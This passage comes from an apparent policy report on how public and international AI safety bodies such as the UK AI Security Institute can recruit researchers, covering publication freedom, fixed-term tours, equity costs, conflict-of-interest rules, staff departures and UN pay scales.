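The US centre offers researchers much less freedom to publish. It had stopped releasing its research by November 2026, and Congress began asking in August why it had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

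The share of its work that the centre releases has fallen to about zero, so the draw in the formula above is now negative. A researcher would have more freedom to publish at Google DeepMind, even with six-month embargoes. At the median preference in the doctoral survey, the centre would have to pay about 18% more than an otherwise identical employer that allowed publishing. That is an extra $36,000 on a $200,000 salary, and the maximum special salary rate for federal staff is a little below $200,000.

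The centre may still be writing reports for officials, and some researchers care more about that than about papers. The secrecy could also be temporary. But a researcher who joined in 2025, when the centre was publishing, has learned that a government can withdraw the freedom to publish without explaining why. A promise in a job advert offers little protection against that, but a clause in a founding treaty might offer more, since one government could not change it alone.

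### CERN and the weapons inspectorates

International organisations have very different rules on disclosure, and those of CERN, the European physics laboratory, are the most generous. Article II of its 1953 Convention bars it from military work and requires that the results of its experimental and theoretical work "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Member states accept this duty when they join, so CERN physicists don't depend on a minister's goodwill to publish.

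CERN can commit to publishing its results because it owns its accelerators and produces its own data. No company loses a trade secret when CERN reports the mass of a particle, and nobody can use the result to hurt anyone. A public body that tested unreleased AI models could expose a company's trade secrets or help someone cause harm by publishing its results.

By contrast, the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) forbids staff, in Article VII, to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work, subject to their responsibilities to the agency. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement also bars the agency itself from publishing what it learns while carrying out the agreement or passing it to outsiders, although it can give specific information to its governing board and to staff who need it. The agency can publish summaries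 of nuclear material if the board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. The organisation that enforces the treaty can release general information about its implementation in line with decisions by its member states, and information about a particular state with that state's express consent. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The head of the organisation can waive the legal immunity of an employee who seriously breaches the rules, which would expose that person to prosecution.

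Inspectors still take these jobs, so strict secrecy does not make recruitment impossible. But nuclear and chemical inspectors often come from governments, militaries and industrial plants, where publishing was never part of the career. Frontier AI researchers mostly come from universities and from companies that, even after the recent restrictions, release hundreds of papers a year. The same rules would therefore make recruitment harder for an AI body than for the nuclear and chemical inspectorates.

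### Publishing under UN staff rules

An international AI body might also adopt the UN's general rules for staff. Under those rules, staff need the Secretary-General's approval to submit an article or book for publication if it relates to the UN's purposes, activities or interests, unless writing it is part of their job. They must not disclose unpublished official information without authorisation, even after they leave. The UN owns the copyright and patents in work staff do as part of their official duties.

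AISI's researchers already accept similar restrictions. They too need clearance to publish, and the Crown owns the copyright in what civil servants write as part of their job. Ownership probably matters little to researchers, because they build careers on having their names on papers, and developers also own their employees' work.

The speed of approval matters much more, because a finding about a new AI model may be out of date within a few months. Under the UN rule, the organisation's leadership approves papers, which is better for researchers than needing agreement from member governments. An AI body could delegate the decision to its chief scientist and set a deadline, after which a paper counts as approved. If each paper instead went to a hundred governments for comment, the right to publish would be worth very little.

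### Combining open research with closed testing

Neither CERN's rule nor the inspectorates' would suit an AI body that handled company secrets and dangerous capabilities. Under CERN's rule, developers would refuse to share unreleased models, and the body would have to publish any weapon instructions it extracted from a model. Under the chemical weapons rule, if the developer took the place of the state, a company could block any result about its own model. If the reports about Google DeepMind are right, companies would use that power to block the comparisons that researchers most want to publish.

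The natural compromise is to split the work between two departments. One would do open research on models that anyone can download, under a publication rule like CERN's, and the other would test unreleased models under inspection rules. The IAEA already works roughly this way. It has published the scientific journal *Nuclear Fusion* since 1960 while keeping its inspection findings confidential.

The open department could probably recruit well because its researchers would publish freely and study models that had recently been close to the frontier. In AISI's latest hacking comparison, downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A treaty could also protect the freedom to publish better than AISI can.

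The testing department would have more trouble recruiting, because its staff would get access to unreleased models but could not write about them, whereas staff at AISI can do both. It could hire from the quarter of scientists who don't value publishing. But in *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists cared more about publishing, and they warned that firms relying on people who don't care may end up with a less able workforce. This would be a serious problem for an AI body, because its testers would have to find dangerous behaviour that a developer's own staff had missed.

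A public body could preserve more of the appeal of being free to publish by limiting how long researchers must keep information secret. Company secrets and dangerous information need different rules. A model's test scores are much less commercially sensitive after its release, and the details of a flaw can be published once the company has fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. A five-year silence like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore too long for the scores and too short for the pathogen instructions.

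Testers could publish most of their findings within months. Developers could have a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to point out confidential material, but not to veto the conclusions. The public body would permanently withhold only details that would help someone cause serious harm. Researchers could accept that fairly easily, since many already support reviewing papers for harm.

Developers might not accept researchers' freedom to publish. A public body without a legal right to test models has to offer terms that companies like, and a company can demand a veto over publication in exchange for earlier access. Access and freedom to publish both attract researchers, but the body negotiates them together and may have to give up some of one to keep the other. If it gives up publishing, it will probably lose some of the researchers who could make best use of the access.

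## Time-limited tours of duty and what follows them

A researcher who would never make a career in government may still agree to work there for two years. The New York Times reported that some AISI staff called their work a "tour of duty", a military phrase for a posting that both sides expect to end. Two years of lower pay cost a researcher much less than ten, and secrecy or slow approvals are easier to tolerate when they are temporary.

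Anyone can resign from a permanent job after two years, so an end date mostly changes how other people see the departure. A researcher who completes a two-year appointment has kept a promise, and may look less restless than one who leaves a permanent post that early. A former employer may also be more willing to hold a job open if it knows when the researcher will return. These advantages are modest, so most of the appeal has to come from the lower cost.

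### What a tour costs

The cost of a tour is

C = (w_company − w_public) × T + E − G

where w is annual pay, T is the length of the tour in years, E is the unvested equity the researcher loses, and G is any later gain in pay or standing. Unvested equity means shares that a company has promised an employee who has not yet worked long enough to own them. Companies commonly hand over such shares in instalments across four years and keep the rest when someone resigns.

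OpenAI's average London package includes about £1.53m a year in shares, so the pay gap already covers shares that would have vested during the tour, at roughly their value when the company granted them. E should therefore include only their growth in value since then, to avoid counting the original value twice.

The mid-career researcher in the earlier pay comparison gives up £664,000 a year, counting only the developer's salary. This researcher is assumed to have an offer from a developer but not to have started, and so has no shares to lose. The senior researcher gives up £2.15m a year in salary and shares, and is assumed to have two years of shares still to vest, which have doubled in value since the grant. The doubling is not an extreme assumption, because Anthropic's valuation roughly doubled between May and November 2026.

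| Cost before tax | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-career researcher, pay given up | £1.33m | £6.64m |
| Senior researcher, pay given up | £4.30m | £21.52m |
| Senior researcher, growth of unvested shares | £3.06m | £3.06m |
| Senior researcher, total | £7.36m | £24.58m |
| Senior researcher, cost per year of service | £3.68m | £2.46m |

A senior researcher who leaves a developer loses unvested shares once, however long the tour lasts, so a short tour costs more per year than a long one. Leaving costs least just after a large block of shares has vested, so letting candidates choose their start date could save them more than any pay rise a public body could offer. AISI has been flexible about start dates at least once. Irving joined in December 2023 but did not start until April 2024, although he spent the gap on family travel and a mathematics project.

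The later gain, G, makes short tours more attractive than long ones. Suppose that two years at AISI raise the mid-career researcher's salary by 10% for the first five years back at a developer. The 10% is a guess, because nobody has published figures on what former AISI staff earn. The raise would be worth about £396,000, which is 30% of the cost of a two-year tour but only 6% of the cost of a ten-year stay. After ten years G could easily be negative, because methods in this field change quickly and an employer may doubt that a long-serving official has kept up.

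The ten-year column hardly matters to some researchers. Resolution, the non-profit that Irving later co-founded, argues that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. A researcher who agrees might see the next two years as the most useful of their career, or as the last good chance to earn a fortune.

### Share sales and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. An employee whose unvested shares were worth £1m at the offer price would have given up £1.45m by resigning that day. The listing has made leaving more expensive for anyone partway through a grant. It has also made leaving harder to plan, because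 the cost can change by a third in a fortnight.

Shares that have already vested, by contrast, make it easier to take a public job. OpenAI let current and former staff sell about $6.6bn of shares in October 2025, and a stock market listing lets shareholders sell on any trading day. A researcher with £5m left after tax could draw 3% of it a year, or £150,000, which is more than AISI's top salary. For that person, AISI's pay would roughly double an already comfortable income.

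Companies usually bar staff from selling shares for about six months after a listing. If Anthropic followed that custom, many of its researchers will first be able to sell freely around May 2027, and public bodies hoping to recruit them would benefit from having posts open then.

Public bodies will have competition from non-profits. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the non-profit Resolution said it expected a large inflow of charitable money to AI safety after Anthropic's listing. It also promised pay well above the norms for non-profits and universities, though it would not match the equity on offer at developers. People made rich by the listing can fund organisations like Resolution or start their own without joining the civil service. The listing therefore probably lets more people afford a tour at AISI but also gives them better alternatives.

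### Fixed terms in Britain and the United States

The two-year term at the AI Security Institute (AISI) owes more to hiring law than to any theory about what attracts researchers, because longer appointments by exception, meaning without open competition, need permission from the Civil Service Commission. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". In its *Research Director* (2025) advert, AISI set its own minimum of 12 months, said it might be able to support secondments, and offered to consider pay above £145,000. A typical recruit by exception can therefore expect to stay between one and two years, unless AISI gets approval for an extension or the recruit wins a post through open competition.

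The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has traditionally used longer terms. Its programme managers, many of them from universities and companies, usually serve three to five years. Each designs and funds a research programme that others carry out, which takes about that long to produce results. Many of AISI's projects are shorter. A test of a new model may take weeks, so a member of its red team can complete dozens in two years. Alignment research is slower, and in two years there may be time for only one serious attempt at a problem.

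The US Digital Service, a White House unit that began in 2014 by bringing in engineers from technology companies to repair government websites, allowed stays of up to four years and also called them tours of duty. In January 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the US DOGE Service and gave it a new purpose, and the following month 21 of its staff resigned together in protest. Short terms limited how much each of them had at stake but did not protect the unit. An organisation that depends on temporary staff needs a steady supply of newcomers, who are the people a change like this is most likely to put off.

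### Conflicts of interest

Public bodies that test AI companies cannot let their staff profit from the results. Hogarth sold his Anthropic stake for this reason. By the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, an undiluted stake would have been worth more than 400 times its value at the start of 2023. British civil servants must declare relevant shareholdings and follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them.

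The written rules are stricter in the United States. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their own finances. Small holdings are exempt, generally up to $15,000 in a listed company that is a party to the matter. Most researchers from a developer would hold far more than that and would have to sell their stake or avoid work on the company's models.

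The US government lets employees defer capital gains tax on shares they sell if they first obtain a certificate of divestiture and put the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. A researcher selling shares for $2m that were worth $400,000 when acquired would owe $320,000 in tax on the gain at the top federal rate of 20%, but with a certificate would pay nothing until selling the new investments. Before the listing, Anthropic's staff would have needed to find a buyer and might have needed the company's consent, so a public market makes this scheme easier to use.

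The certificate does not help with unvested shares, because researchers cannot sell shares they do not yet own. A company could offer to keep the shares vesting during a tour, but the researcher would still have a stake in the company's success. Another American law generally bars outside employers from topping up a federal salary, which rules out British-style secondments on full private pay.

Federal ethics rules also normally keep new employees away from specific matters involving a former employer for one year, unless the agency authorises the work. That would be half of a two-year tour at the US centre. The centre could assign a former OpenAI researcher to Google's models in the meantime, but that person's most valuable knowledge may be about OpenAI's. Stricter rules protect the credibility of the tests, but they take away more of a tour's value the shorter it is.

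### Who has left AISI, and where they went

Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-creator of the institute, left in August 2024 after two years in government and did not name a new employer, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. Irving announced his departure in May 2026, a little over two years after he started. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, wrote at the end of 2025 that he had joined only a few months earlier (Beaumont (2025), *Our 2025 year in review*). By August 2026 he was returning to GCHQ. Leung stepped back in September, about three years after helping to found the institute, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, the Cabinet Office said. Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk adviser at the institute, now works for the Constellation Institute, an AI safety organisation, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against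 evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

AISI replaced its director and lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its full-time chief technology officer in about five months. The new director, Henry de Zoete, is a technology founder and longtime government adviser who helped set up the institute, and the new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, has spent ten years in government departments, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Neither appointment replaces the research experience the institute lost when Irving left.

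He left as part of the largest known group departure. In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment research group, had started a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Its founders include Irving and two other members of the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more AISI researchers were to join. The alignment team had run the Alignment Project, a £30m research programme. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, California, but it also employs people remotely in London, so an AISI researcher can join without moving.

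Resolution's founders chose not to join a developer, partly because they shared Irving's view that the companies' safety research was too narrow. They also thought that if they found only evidence that alignment was very hard, they could say so more loudly from outside. They expected to raise $100m to $150m at first. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, awarded them $160m, of which $52m depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is about £119m, nearly two years of AISI's budget, and Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff by 2028.

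Resolution admitted that experienced researchers were scarce and that its own hiring might make this worse. It has no plans to recruit people who need a lot of mentoring, whereas AISI does, and Irving called AISI one of the best places for people early in their careers. AISI may train researchers whom better-paying non-profits then hire, which would help the field but hurt AISI's own research.

AISI publishes no turnover figure. A rough estimate is possible from the length of stay, because in a steady state

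hires per year = number of staff / average stay in years

With 100 technical staff, an average stay of two years would mean replacing 50 people a year, and an average of four years would mean 25. Most of these moves would never reach the news. The leavers described so far are senior people whose choices attract attention, and none went straight to a developer. Tomek Korbak, a less senior researcher, co-led a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning while at AISI in mid-2025 and later worked at OpenAI. There are probably others, but the known cases are too few to tell whether developers hire one AISI leaver in ten or half of them.

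Evidence that hiring problems hold back AISI's work is also thin. The New York Times called recruitment a challenge in May 2026, and Irving used his farewell essay to ask experienced research directors to take over his job. In October, AISI's job board was still inviting interest in research director posts, more than a year after the 2025 advert, which had offered successful candidates one of three teams to lead or a new one to build. But at least four of the board's eight openings were general invitations to express interest rather than defined jobs. An employer may keep such invitations open permanently to attract good people, so they are as consistent with a healthy institute as with an understaffed one.

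### Lost knowledge and the revolving door

Critics of short tours usually complain that officials leave just as they become useful. At AISI the risk is greatest for knowledge that nobody writes down, such as who at a developer will answer an awkward question. Because the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, losing a chief technology officer who knew the companies well could hurt it more than losing a good engineer. It has kept some of this knowledge by giving Irving and Leung smaller roles.

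Turnover also brings in knowledge that AISI cannot get any other way, because developers keep their training methods secret. A researcher who left a developer last month knows much better what to look for than one who left in 2023, even while respecting a duty of confidentiality. Permanent staff would lose touch with the companies' methods within a few years.

The harder problem is that a tester on a two-year contract will soon need another job, and the companies under test pay best. In September 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised a related case in its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance*. Matt Clifford had advised the Prime Minister on AI and represented the government in preparing the 2023 summit that launched AISI. He had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on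 AI. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusing him from particular decisions. Clifford was not a tester, and her complaint was about holding both jobs at once. But his appointment would have shown AISI researchers how much a developer values people who know the government.

Research on other regulators is mixed. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the SEC, a US financial regulator, who later joined firms defending its targets had mostly been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because toughness showed skill. AISI's red team looks more like the SEC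 lawyers, because a researcher who breaks a company's safeguards in six hours gives that company a good reason to hire them.

The patent result is a better warning about the people who write up the findings, because softening a paragraph shows no skill and is hard to detect. A waiting period for them would help. Britain already requires senior officials to seek approval for related outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. Extending a long ban to all testers would be a mistake, because it would add two more years of lost pay to a two-year tour, roughly doubling its cost to them.

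### Tenure limits in international bodies

Several international organisations limit how long staff can stay. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits nearly all professional staff to seven years in total, but exempts language specialists and support staff. One OPCW vacancy offers a first contract of two years with six months' probation. The CTBTO, the body preparing to verify the treaty banning nuclear tests, has the same seven-year limit, which it justifies by staff rotation and knowledge transfer, with an emphasis on succession planning.

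In these bodies the limit on tenure does more to share out posts among countries than to attract recruits, because turnover opens posts to more nationalities. Member states discussed letting the OPCW rehire former staff. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), most delegations supported modest changes, but some objected that rehiring could further disadvantage under-represented regions, and the states could not agree.

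The drawback of the limit became obvious at about the same time. The OPCW's member states noted in the decision *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) that 21 inspection team leaders would reach their limit in 2023. The pandemic had reduced inspections for three years, so newer inspectors lacked the experience to replace them, and the organisation expected a shortage in 2023 and 2024. AISI could have a similar problem because it hired many people in a short period on terms of the same length, so they may leave together.

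The OPCW has since loosened the rule a little at a time:

| Year | Change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, renewed to 2022 | Rehire former inspectors for up to three years | By 2022, at most 20% of inspectors, and only if no other qualified candidate is available |
| 2023 | Extend contracts by a year, up to three times | At most 10 staff at once |
| 2025 | Rehire former staff for another seven years | At most 20 staff at once, once each, normally after a three-year break |

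In 2023, OPCW member states acknowledged that the tenure policy might limit the organisation's ability to carry out its mandate, but they refused to abandon it (OPCW, 2023). In 2025, the Executive Council again called the body a "non-career organisation" and scheduled a review for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW does use the exemptions. Its *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* vacancy, for example, is open only to former inspectors and offers exactly three years. Member states have had to negotiate each small change, often over several meetings, so a new AI body should settle its exemptions before it hires anyone.

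The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental research institute based in Heidelberg, is a closer model for scientists. It generally limits staff to nine years and expects them to take what they have learned to universities and institutes in its member states. A biologist who starts a laboratory there at 35 can finish a major project and leave with a stronger record, so the job works as a stage in a career. A nine-year limit would rarely affect AI researchers, because few now stay with any employer that long.

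An international body could also borrow staff from governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this with "cost-free experts", whose salaries member states pay. Governments could lend researchers to an AI body and pay them on AISI's scale, or a higher one, while the body kept its own pay scale. But in the 1990s, when the United Nations' peacekeeping department relied on more than a hundred military officers whom governments had lent without charge, most came from richer countries, and poorer members complained that the lenders were gaining influence. The General Assembly ordered the UN to phase the practice out. UN rules now allow such loans mainly for very specialised expertise that the organisation lacks, or for urgent temporary help with a new mandate.

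Frontier AI testing would qualify on either ground, at least at first. But even fewer countries can spare AI researchers than can spare army officers, so American, British and Chinese staff would probably dominate. Borrowing staff from companies would be worse than borrowing them from governments, since UN rules stop staff from accepting outside pay without permission and a tester paid by a developer would not be credible.

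### Whether two years is long enough

A post produces little while it stands empty or while a newcomer is learning the job. If a tour lasts T months, the newcomer needs r months to become fully useful and the post stands empty for v months between occupants, then the useful share of the time is

(T − r) / (T + v)

Suppose that a recruit to AISI takes three months to become productive (r) and that the post is empty for two months between tours (v). A 24-month tour then gives 21 useful months out of 26, a useful share of 81%. International bodies hire more slowly, and their recruits often have to move countries. If r is six months and v is nine, the useful share is 55% for a two-year tour, 74% for a four-year tour and 84% for a seven-year tour.

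With a fixed term, unlike an ordinary resignation, everyone knows the leaving date in advance. A body that starts recruiting nine months before that date could close the gap between occupants and raise the useful share of a two-year tour to 75%. Few bodies would reach that figure, because some staff will leave early and some rules may stop bodies from advertising a post that is still filled.

A non-renewable two-year contract is therefore too short for an international AI body that hires at the usual pace. The OPCW's model would suit it better: a first contract of two years, renewable up to a longer limit. Researchers could still treat the job as a two-year tour and leave at the first renewal without embarrassment, or stay if they liked it.

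Researchers who stay longer also get more useful work done for each pound they sacrifice. With nine months between occupants and six months to settle in, the mid-career researcher gives up about £74,000 for every useful month on a two-year tour and £63,000 on a four-year tour. Someone who took the job to make AI less dangerous, and who can afford either, would get more done for the money by signing on again.

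## Pay and appointment rules in the international civil service

A researcher on a tour at an international AI body would probably earn a United Nations salary. A mid-level UN professional in Geneva takes home about two-thirds more than an AISI Level 5 researcher in London, mainly because UN salaries are free of national income tax. Developers still pay far more than either, so the body would have to rely on attractions other than pay nearly as much as AISI does. The hiring rules are a bigger problem. AISI won exceptions from one national regulator, while an international body answers to many governments, each with a view on whose citizens should get the posts.

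### How the UN builds a salary

Most UN bodies share one set of pay rules, the UN common system. It covers around 131,000 staff in roughly 30 organisations and cost $15.8bn in 2024, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *A UN Civil Service Worth Paying For* (2026). That is about $121,000 a person, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends on each worker. The system exists partly to stop UN agencies from competing with each other for staff, so a special scale for AI researchers would go against that purpose.

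The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC), an expert body that the General Assembly created in 1974, oversees the rules. Professional pay follows the Noblemaire principle, named after Georges Noblemaire, who chaired a League of Nations committee on the subject in 1921. The principle is that an international employer must be able to recruit from every member country, including the one that pays its own civil servants best. UN pay therefore tracks the best-paid national civil service, currently the US federal civil service.

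The ICSC checks from time to time whether another country has overtaken the United States in civil service pay. Its *Report of the International Civil Service Commission for 2025* (2025) compared cash pay, adjusted for living costs, and found that Austria paid 25.6% less than the United States, France 28%, Germany 30% and the Netherlands 36.4%. Staff representatives wanted Switzerland and Singapore included, but the Commission left them out because its method needs a large civil service and detailed data on grades.

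UN pay is supposed to stay between 10% and 20% above US federal pay, and the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) steps in if the gap falls below 13% or rises above 17%. The ICSC (2026) puts the gap at 17%, so UN pay has little room to grow faster than US federal pay, whatever happens to pay at AI companies.

Professional staff have grades from P-1 to P-5, followed by two director grades, D-1 and D-2. The UN deducts an internal levy, called staff assessment, from their gross salaries. The ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* gives a 2026 gross salary of $109,324 for a P-4 on the lowest step. The levy takes 17% of the first $50,000, 24% of the next $50,000 and 30% of the remaining $9,324, leaving a net base salary of $86,027, which is the same worldwide.

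The UN then adds a post adjustment for the cost of living at each duty station. If N is the net base salary and m is the local multiplier, take-home pay is

N × (1 + m/100)

In April 2026 the ICSC listed multipliers of 89.4 for Switzerland and 79.0 for the United Kingdom. These change with prices and exchange rates, so they are only a guide to other months.

Most countries do not tax UN salaries, under a 1946 convention on the UN's privileges. The United States taxes its own citizens who work for the UN, but the UN refunds them. An AI body would need a similar arrangement, since many of the people it wanted would be American.

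Staff who move abroad can also get help with rent, school fees and travel home, plus allowances for dependants. These benefits are worth more to a diplomat with teenage children than to a single 27-year-old researcher. *Are UN staff actually overpaid?* (casquebleu, 2025) argues that some elements of the package may no longer fit the UN's mandates and staff. Even parents have fared poorly, because the General Assembly has refused for more than a decade to raise the child allowance.

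### Take-home pay compared with AISI

The table compares the lowest step of two UN grades with AISI salaries of £110,000 (Level 5) and £145,000 (Level 7). The AISI figures are after UK income tax and National Insurance, and the UN figures are converted at $1.34 to the pound. Neither set of figures accounts for family allowances or staff pension contributions.

| Annual take-home pay | AISI, London | UN, Geneva | UN, London |
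|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-career: Level 5 or P-4 | £72,400 | £121,600 | £114,900 |
| Senior: Level 7 or P-5 | £88,600 | £145,800 | £137,800 |

The London column gives the fairer comparison because Geneva is more expensive. It also reflects real jobs, since the International Maritime Organization is based in London and pays on the common scale. In London, the P-4 takes home 59% more than the Level 5 researcher, and the P-5 takes home 55% more than the Level 7.

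The international post pays more. An AISI researcher would need a salary of about £195,000 to take home as much as the P-4, and about £238,000 to match the P-5. Either salary would need approval from Britain's Chief Secretary, and both exceed the £162,500 maximum for AISI's director. The UN pension is also based on close to full pay, whereas AISI's excludes the technical allowance.

The extra money from a UN post closes little of the gap with developers' pay. The mid-career researcher with a £791,000 salary from OpenAI would take home about £431,000. They would give up £359,000 a year after tax by joining AISI and £316,000, or 12% less, by taking a P-4 post in London. The senior researcher's annual loss falls by only 4%, from £1.15m to £1.10m. A UN salary could matter to someone worried about paying the rent on an AISI salary, but it would hardly affect the decision of someone comparing it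 with a developer's shares.

### Extra pay for scarce skills

The common scale pays everyone in a grade alike, whatever their profession. A lawyer and a machine learning engineer who both join as P-4s in Geneva get the same salary. In 1997 the heads of the UN agencies, meeting as the ACC (1997), listed among their issues a plan to vary pay by skill or function, which grew out of earlier proposals for "special occupational rates". The 2026 scale contains no such rates.

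The system has a recruitment incentive, which the General Assembly approved in 2015 for experts in highly specialised fields when an organisation cannot otherwise attract qualified people. It can reach 25% of net base salary for each year of the contract. For a new P-5, that is up to $25,791 (about £19,200) a year, compared with AISI's taxable allowance of £73,475 at Level 7.

A review by the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) found that only three organisations had paid the recruitment incentive by 2022. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) paid a software developer in Geneva $17,500 in three instalments, UNICEF paid a partnerships specialist in Washington $15,000, and the UN Development Programme had made one payment earlier. The agencies' personnel managers defended the low numbers, saying that the incentive was meant for rare cases and that many organisations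 had to change their financial and staff rules, and consult their governing bodies, before they could offer it.

WIPO is one of the richer agencies because it earns most of its income from patent and trademark fees. It could presumably have afforded much more than $17,500 for a developer it struggled to find. A well-funded AI body might have the same difficulty, because the rules would still limit its offers.

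An under-secretary-general, the highest rank on the scale, would take home about £245,000 in Geneva, well below the £431,000 that the mid-career researcher would take home from OpenAI. Britain's Treasury can approve an exceptional salary for an individual, but an organisation in the common system would have to ask its member states to change the rules or leave the scale.

The ICSC has heard that agencies struggle to recruit technical staff. Some of its members cautiously suggested that posts might stay vacant because of financial difficulties, too few suitable candidates or the need to balance nationalities. The evidence cannot settle the cause because, as the Center on International Cooperation points out, the Commission noted that data on attracting and keeping staff were unavailable.

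In a 2023 staff survey, professional staff ranked pay third among their reasons for joining the UN, second among reasons for staying and sixth among reasons for leaving. The survey covered only people who had accepted a UN job, not those who turned one down over money, so the ranking probably understates how much pay matters to outsiders.

### The 2026 review of the pay package

In July 2026 the ICSC finished a multi-year review of the whole package. It recommended changes to family and education support, field allowances, rent subsidies and pay during remote work, to start in July 2027 if the General Assembly agrees. Its summary lists nothing new for scarce skills. The aim was to contain costs while keeping the package competitive, and most of the argument concerned existing benefits. FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations, welcomed the retention of the grant for children at university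 in *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026).

The decision on salaries matters more to a new recruit. The General Assembly had asked the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) to consider lowering the target for UN pay relative to US federal pay. The ICSC said it would report in 2028 and proposed freezing net pay in New York until the end of that year. Because New York is the base for the post adjustment, the freeze would also reduce purchasing power in other cities, though unevenly.

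If prices rose 3% in each of 2027 and 2028, frozen pay would buy about 6% less by the end of 2028. The new P-5 in London would lose about £8,000 a year in purchasing power but would still earn much more than someone at AISI's Level 7. FICSA warned that a freeze would damage morale and trust.

The common system is also stricter about remote work than many AI employers. In 2025 the ICSC decided that staff who choose to work away from their duty station for more than 60 working days a year should lose some benefits, including the rent subsidy. Their post adjustment would be set at the rate for whichever place is cheaper. A researcher who wanted to spend half the year in California would need the employer's permission and might lose money.

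### Organisations that set their own pay

Some international organisations are outside the common system. The World Bank Group and the International Monetary Fund are UN specialised agencies with their own pay scales, according to the ICSC's guide to salaries. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also sets its own pay scales, as does CERN in *Salary Scales*.

The International Civil Service Commission's 2025 comparison put net pay 26% higher at the OECD and 30.2% higher at the World Bank than in the UN common system. Some commission members thought the comparison unfair, since the Bank earns its own income while most UN agencies depend on government contributions. The agencies' personnel managers, however, described both organisations as direct competitors that recruit from much the same labour markets.

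A P-5 post in London with the World Bank's 30% premium would pay about £179,000 after tax, and the senior researcher would still lose £1.06m a year by taking it. Independence from the common system would therefore help an AI body mainly by letting it pay a premium for AI skills without raising everyone's salary, which is roughly what AISI's technical allowance does within the civil service.

The founders of an AI inspectorate would have to decide early whether to accept the statute of the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC). The IAEA and the nuclear test-ban body CTBTO, two of the most obvious models for an inspectorate, have both accepted it. If the founders copied those bodies' agreements without much thought, they would probably adopt the pay scale too.

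### Independence from governments

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. An AISI researcher, by contrast, is a civil servant who serves the British government. The international rule could attract researchers who distrust national politics, particularly after the upheaval at the US centre.

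The protection has limits. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the first head of the OPCW, about a year into his second term. Member states voted him out by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstaining. The International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back.

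The United States had managed to remove the director of an international inspectorate, much as Collin Burns was removed from the US centre because of a change of mood in Washington. But in the director's case, Washington first had to win a vote, and a tribunal outside its control reviewed the result. Those safeguards have some value to a senior recruit, though a tribunal cannot restore a mission that has changed for the worse in the meantime.

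### Competence and nationality

Article 101 of the UN Charter requires the UN to hire for "the highest standards of efficiency, competence, and integrity", with due regard for recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The text puts competence before geography. The IAEA's statute has a similar rule that also refers to how much each member contributes.

The UN Secretariat, the organisation's central staff, calculates a desirable range of posts for each country. The midpoint of the range depends 55% on the share of the UN budget the country pays, 40% on membership, which counts equally for every country, and 5% on population. The ranges apply to only some of the Secretariat's posts, and they are guides for hiring, not quotas.

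In an AI body with 100 researchers and all 193 UN members, the formula would give the United States a midpoint of 12 or 13 posts, China about 12 and Britain two or three, at the contribution rates for 2025 to 2027. Together these countries would get little more than a quarter of the jobs, although they are home to most of the people who have built or tested frontier models. The body would look for the other 70 or so researchers in countries with far fewer candidates.

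The nationality rule might be easier to meet than it sounds, because it depends on researchers' nationality and not on where they work. An Indian or Canadian researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco counts towards India or Canada. A body that searched the developers' staff for under-represented nationalities could satisfy much of the rule while still hiring people with frontier experience, though it might have to pass over a better American for a slightly weaker applicant.

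AISI doesn't face this trade-off because it can hire people of nearly any nationality for technical jobs without balancing nationalities. An AI body could come closer to that freedom if it had fewer members or if its treaty set a separate rule for technical posts. It could also use a different weighting from the UN's. A formula based only on contributions would raise the American share to 22 posts and reduce the number reserved for countries with no AI industry.

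### Grades, experience and hiring times

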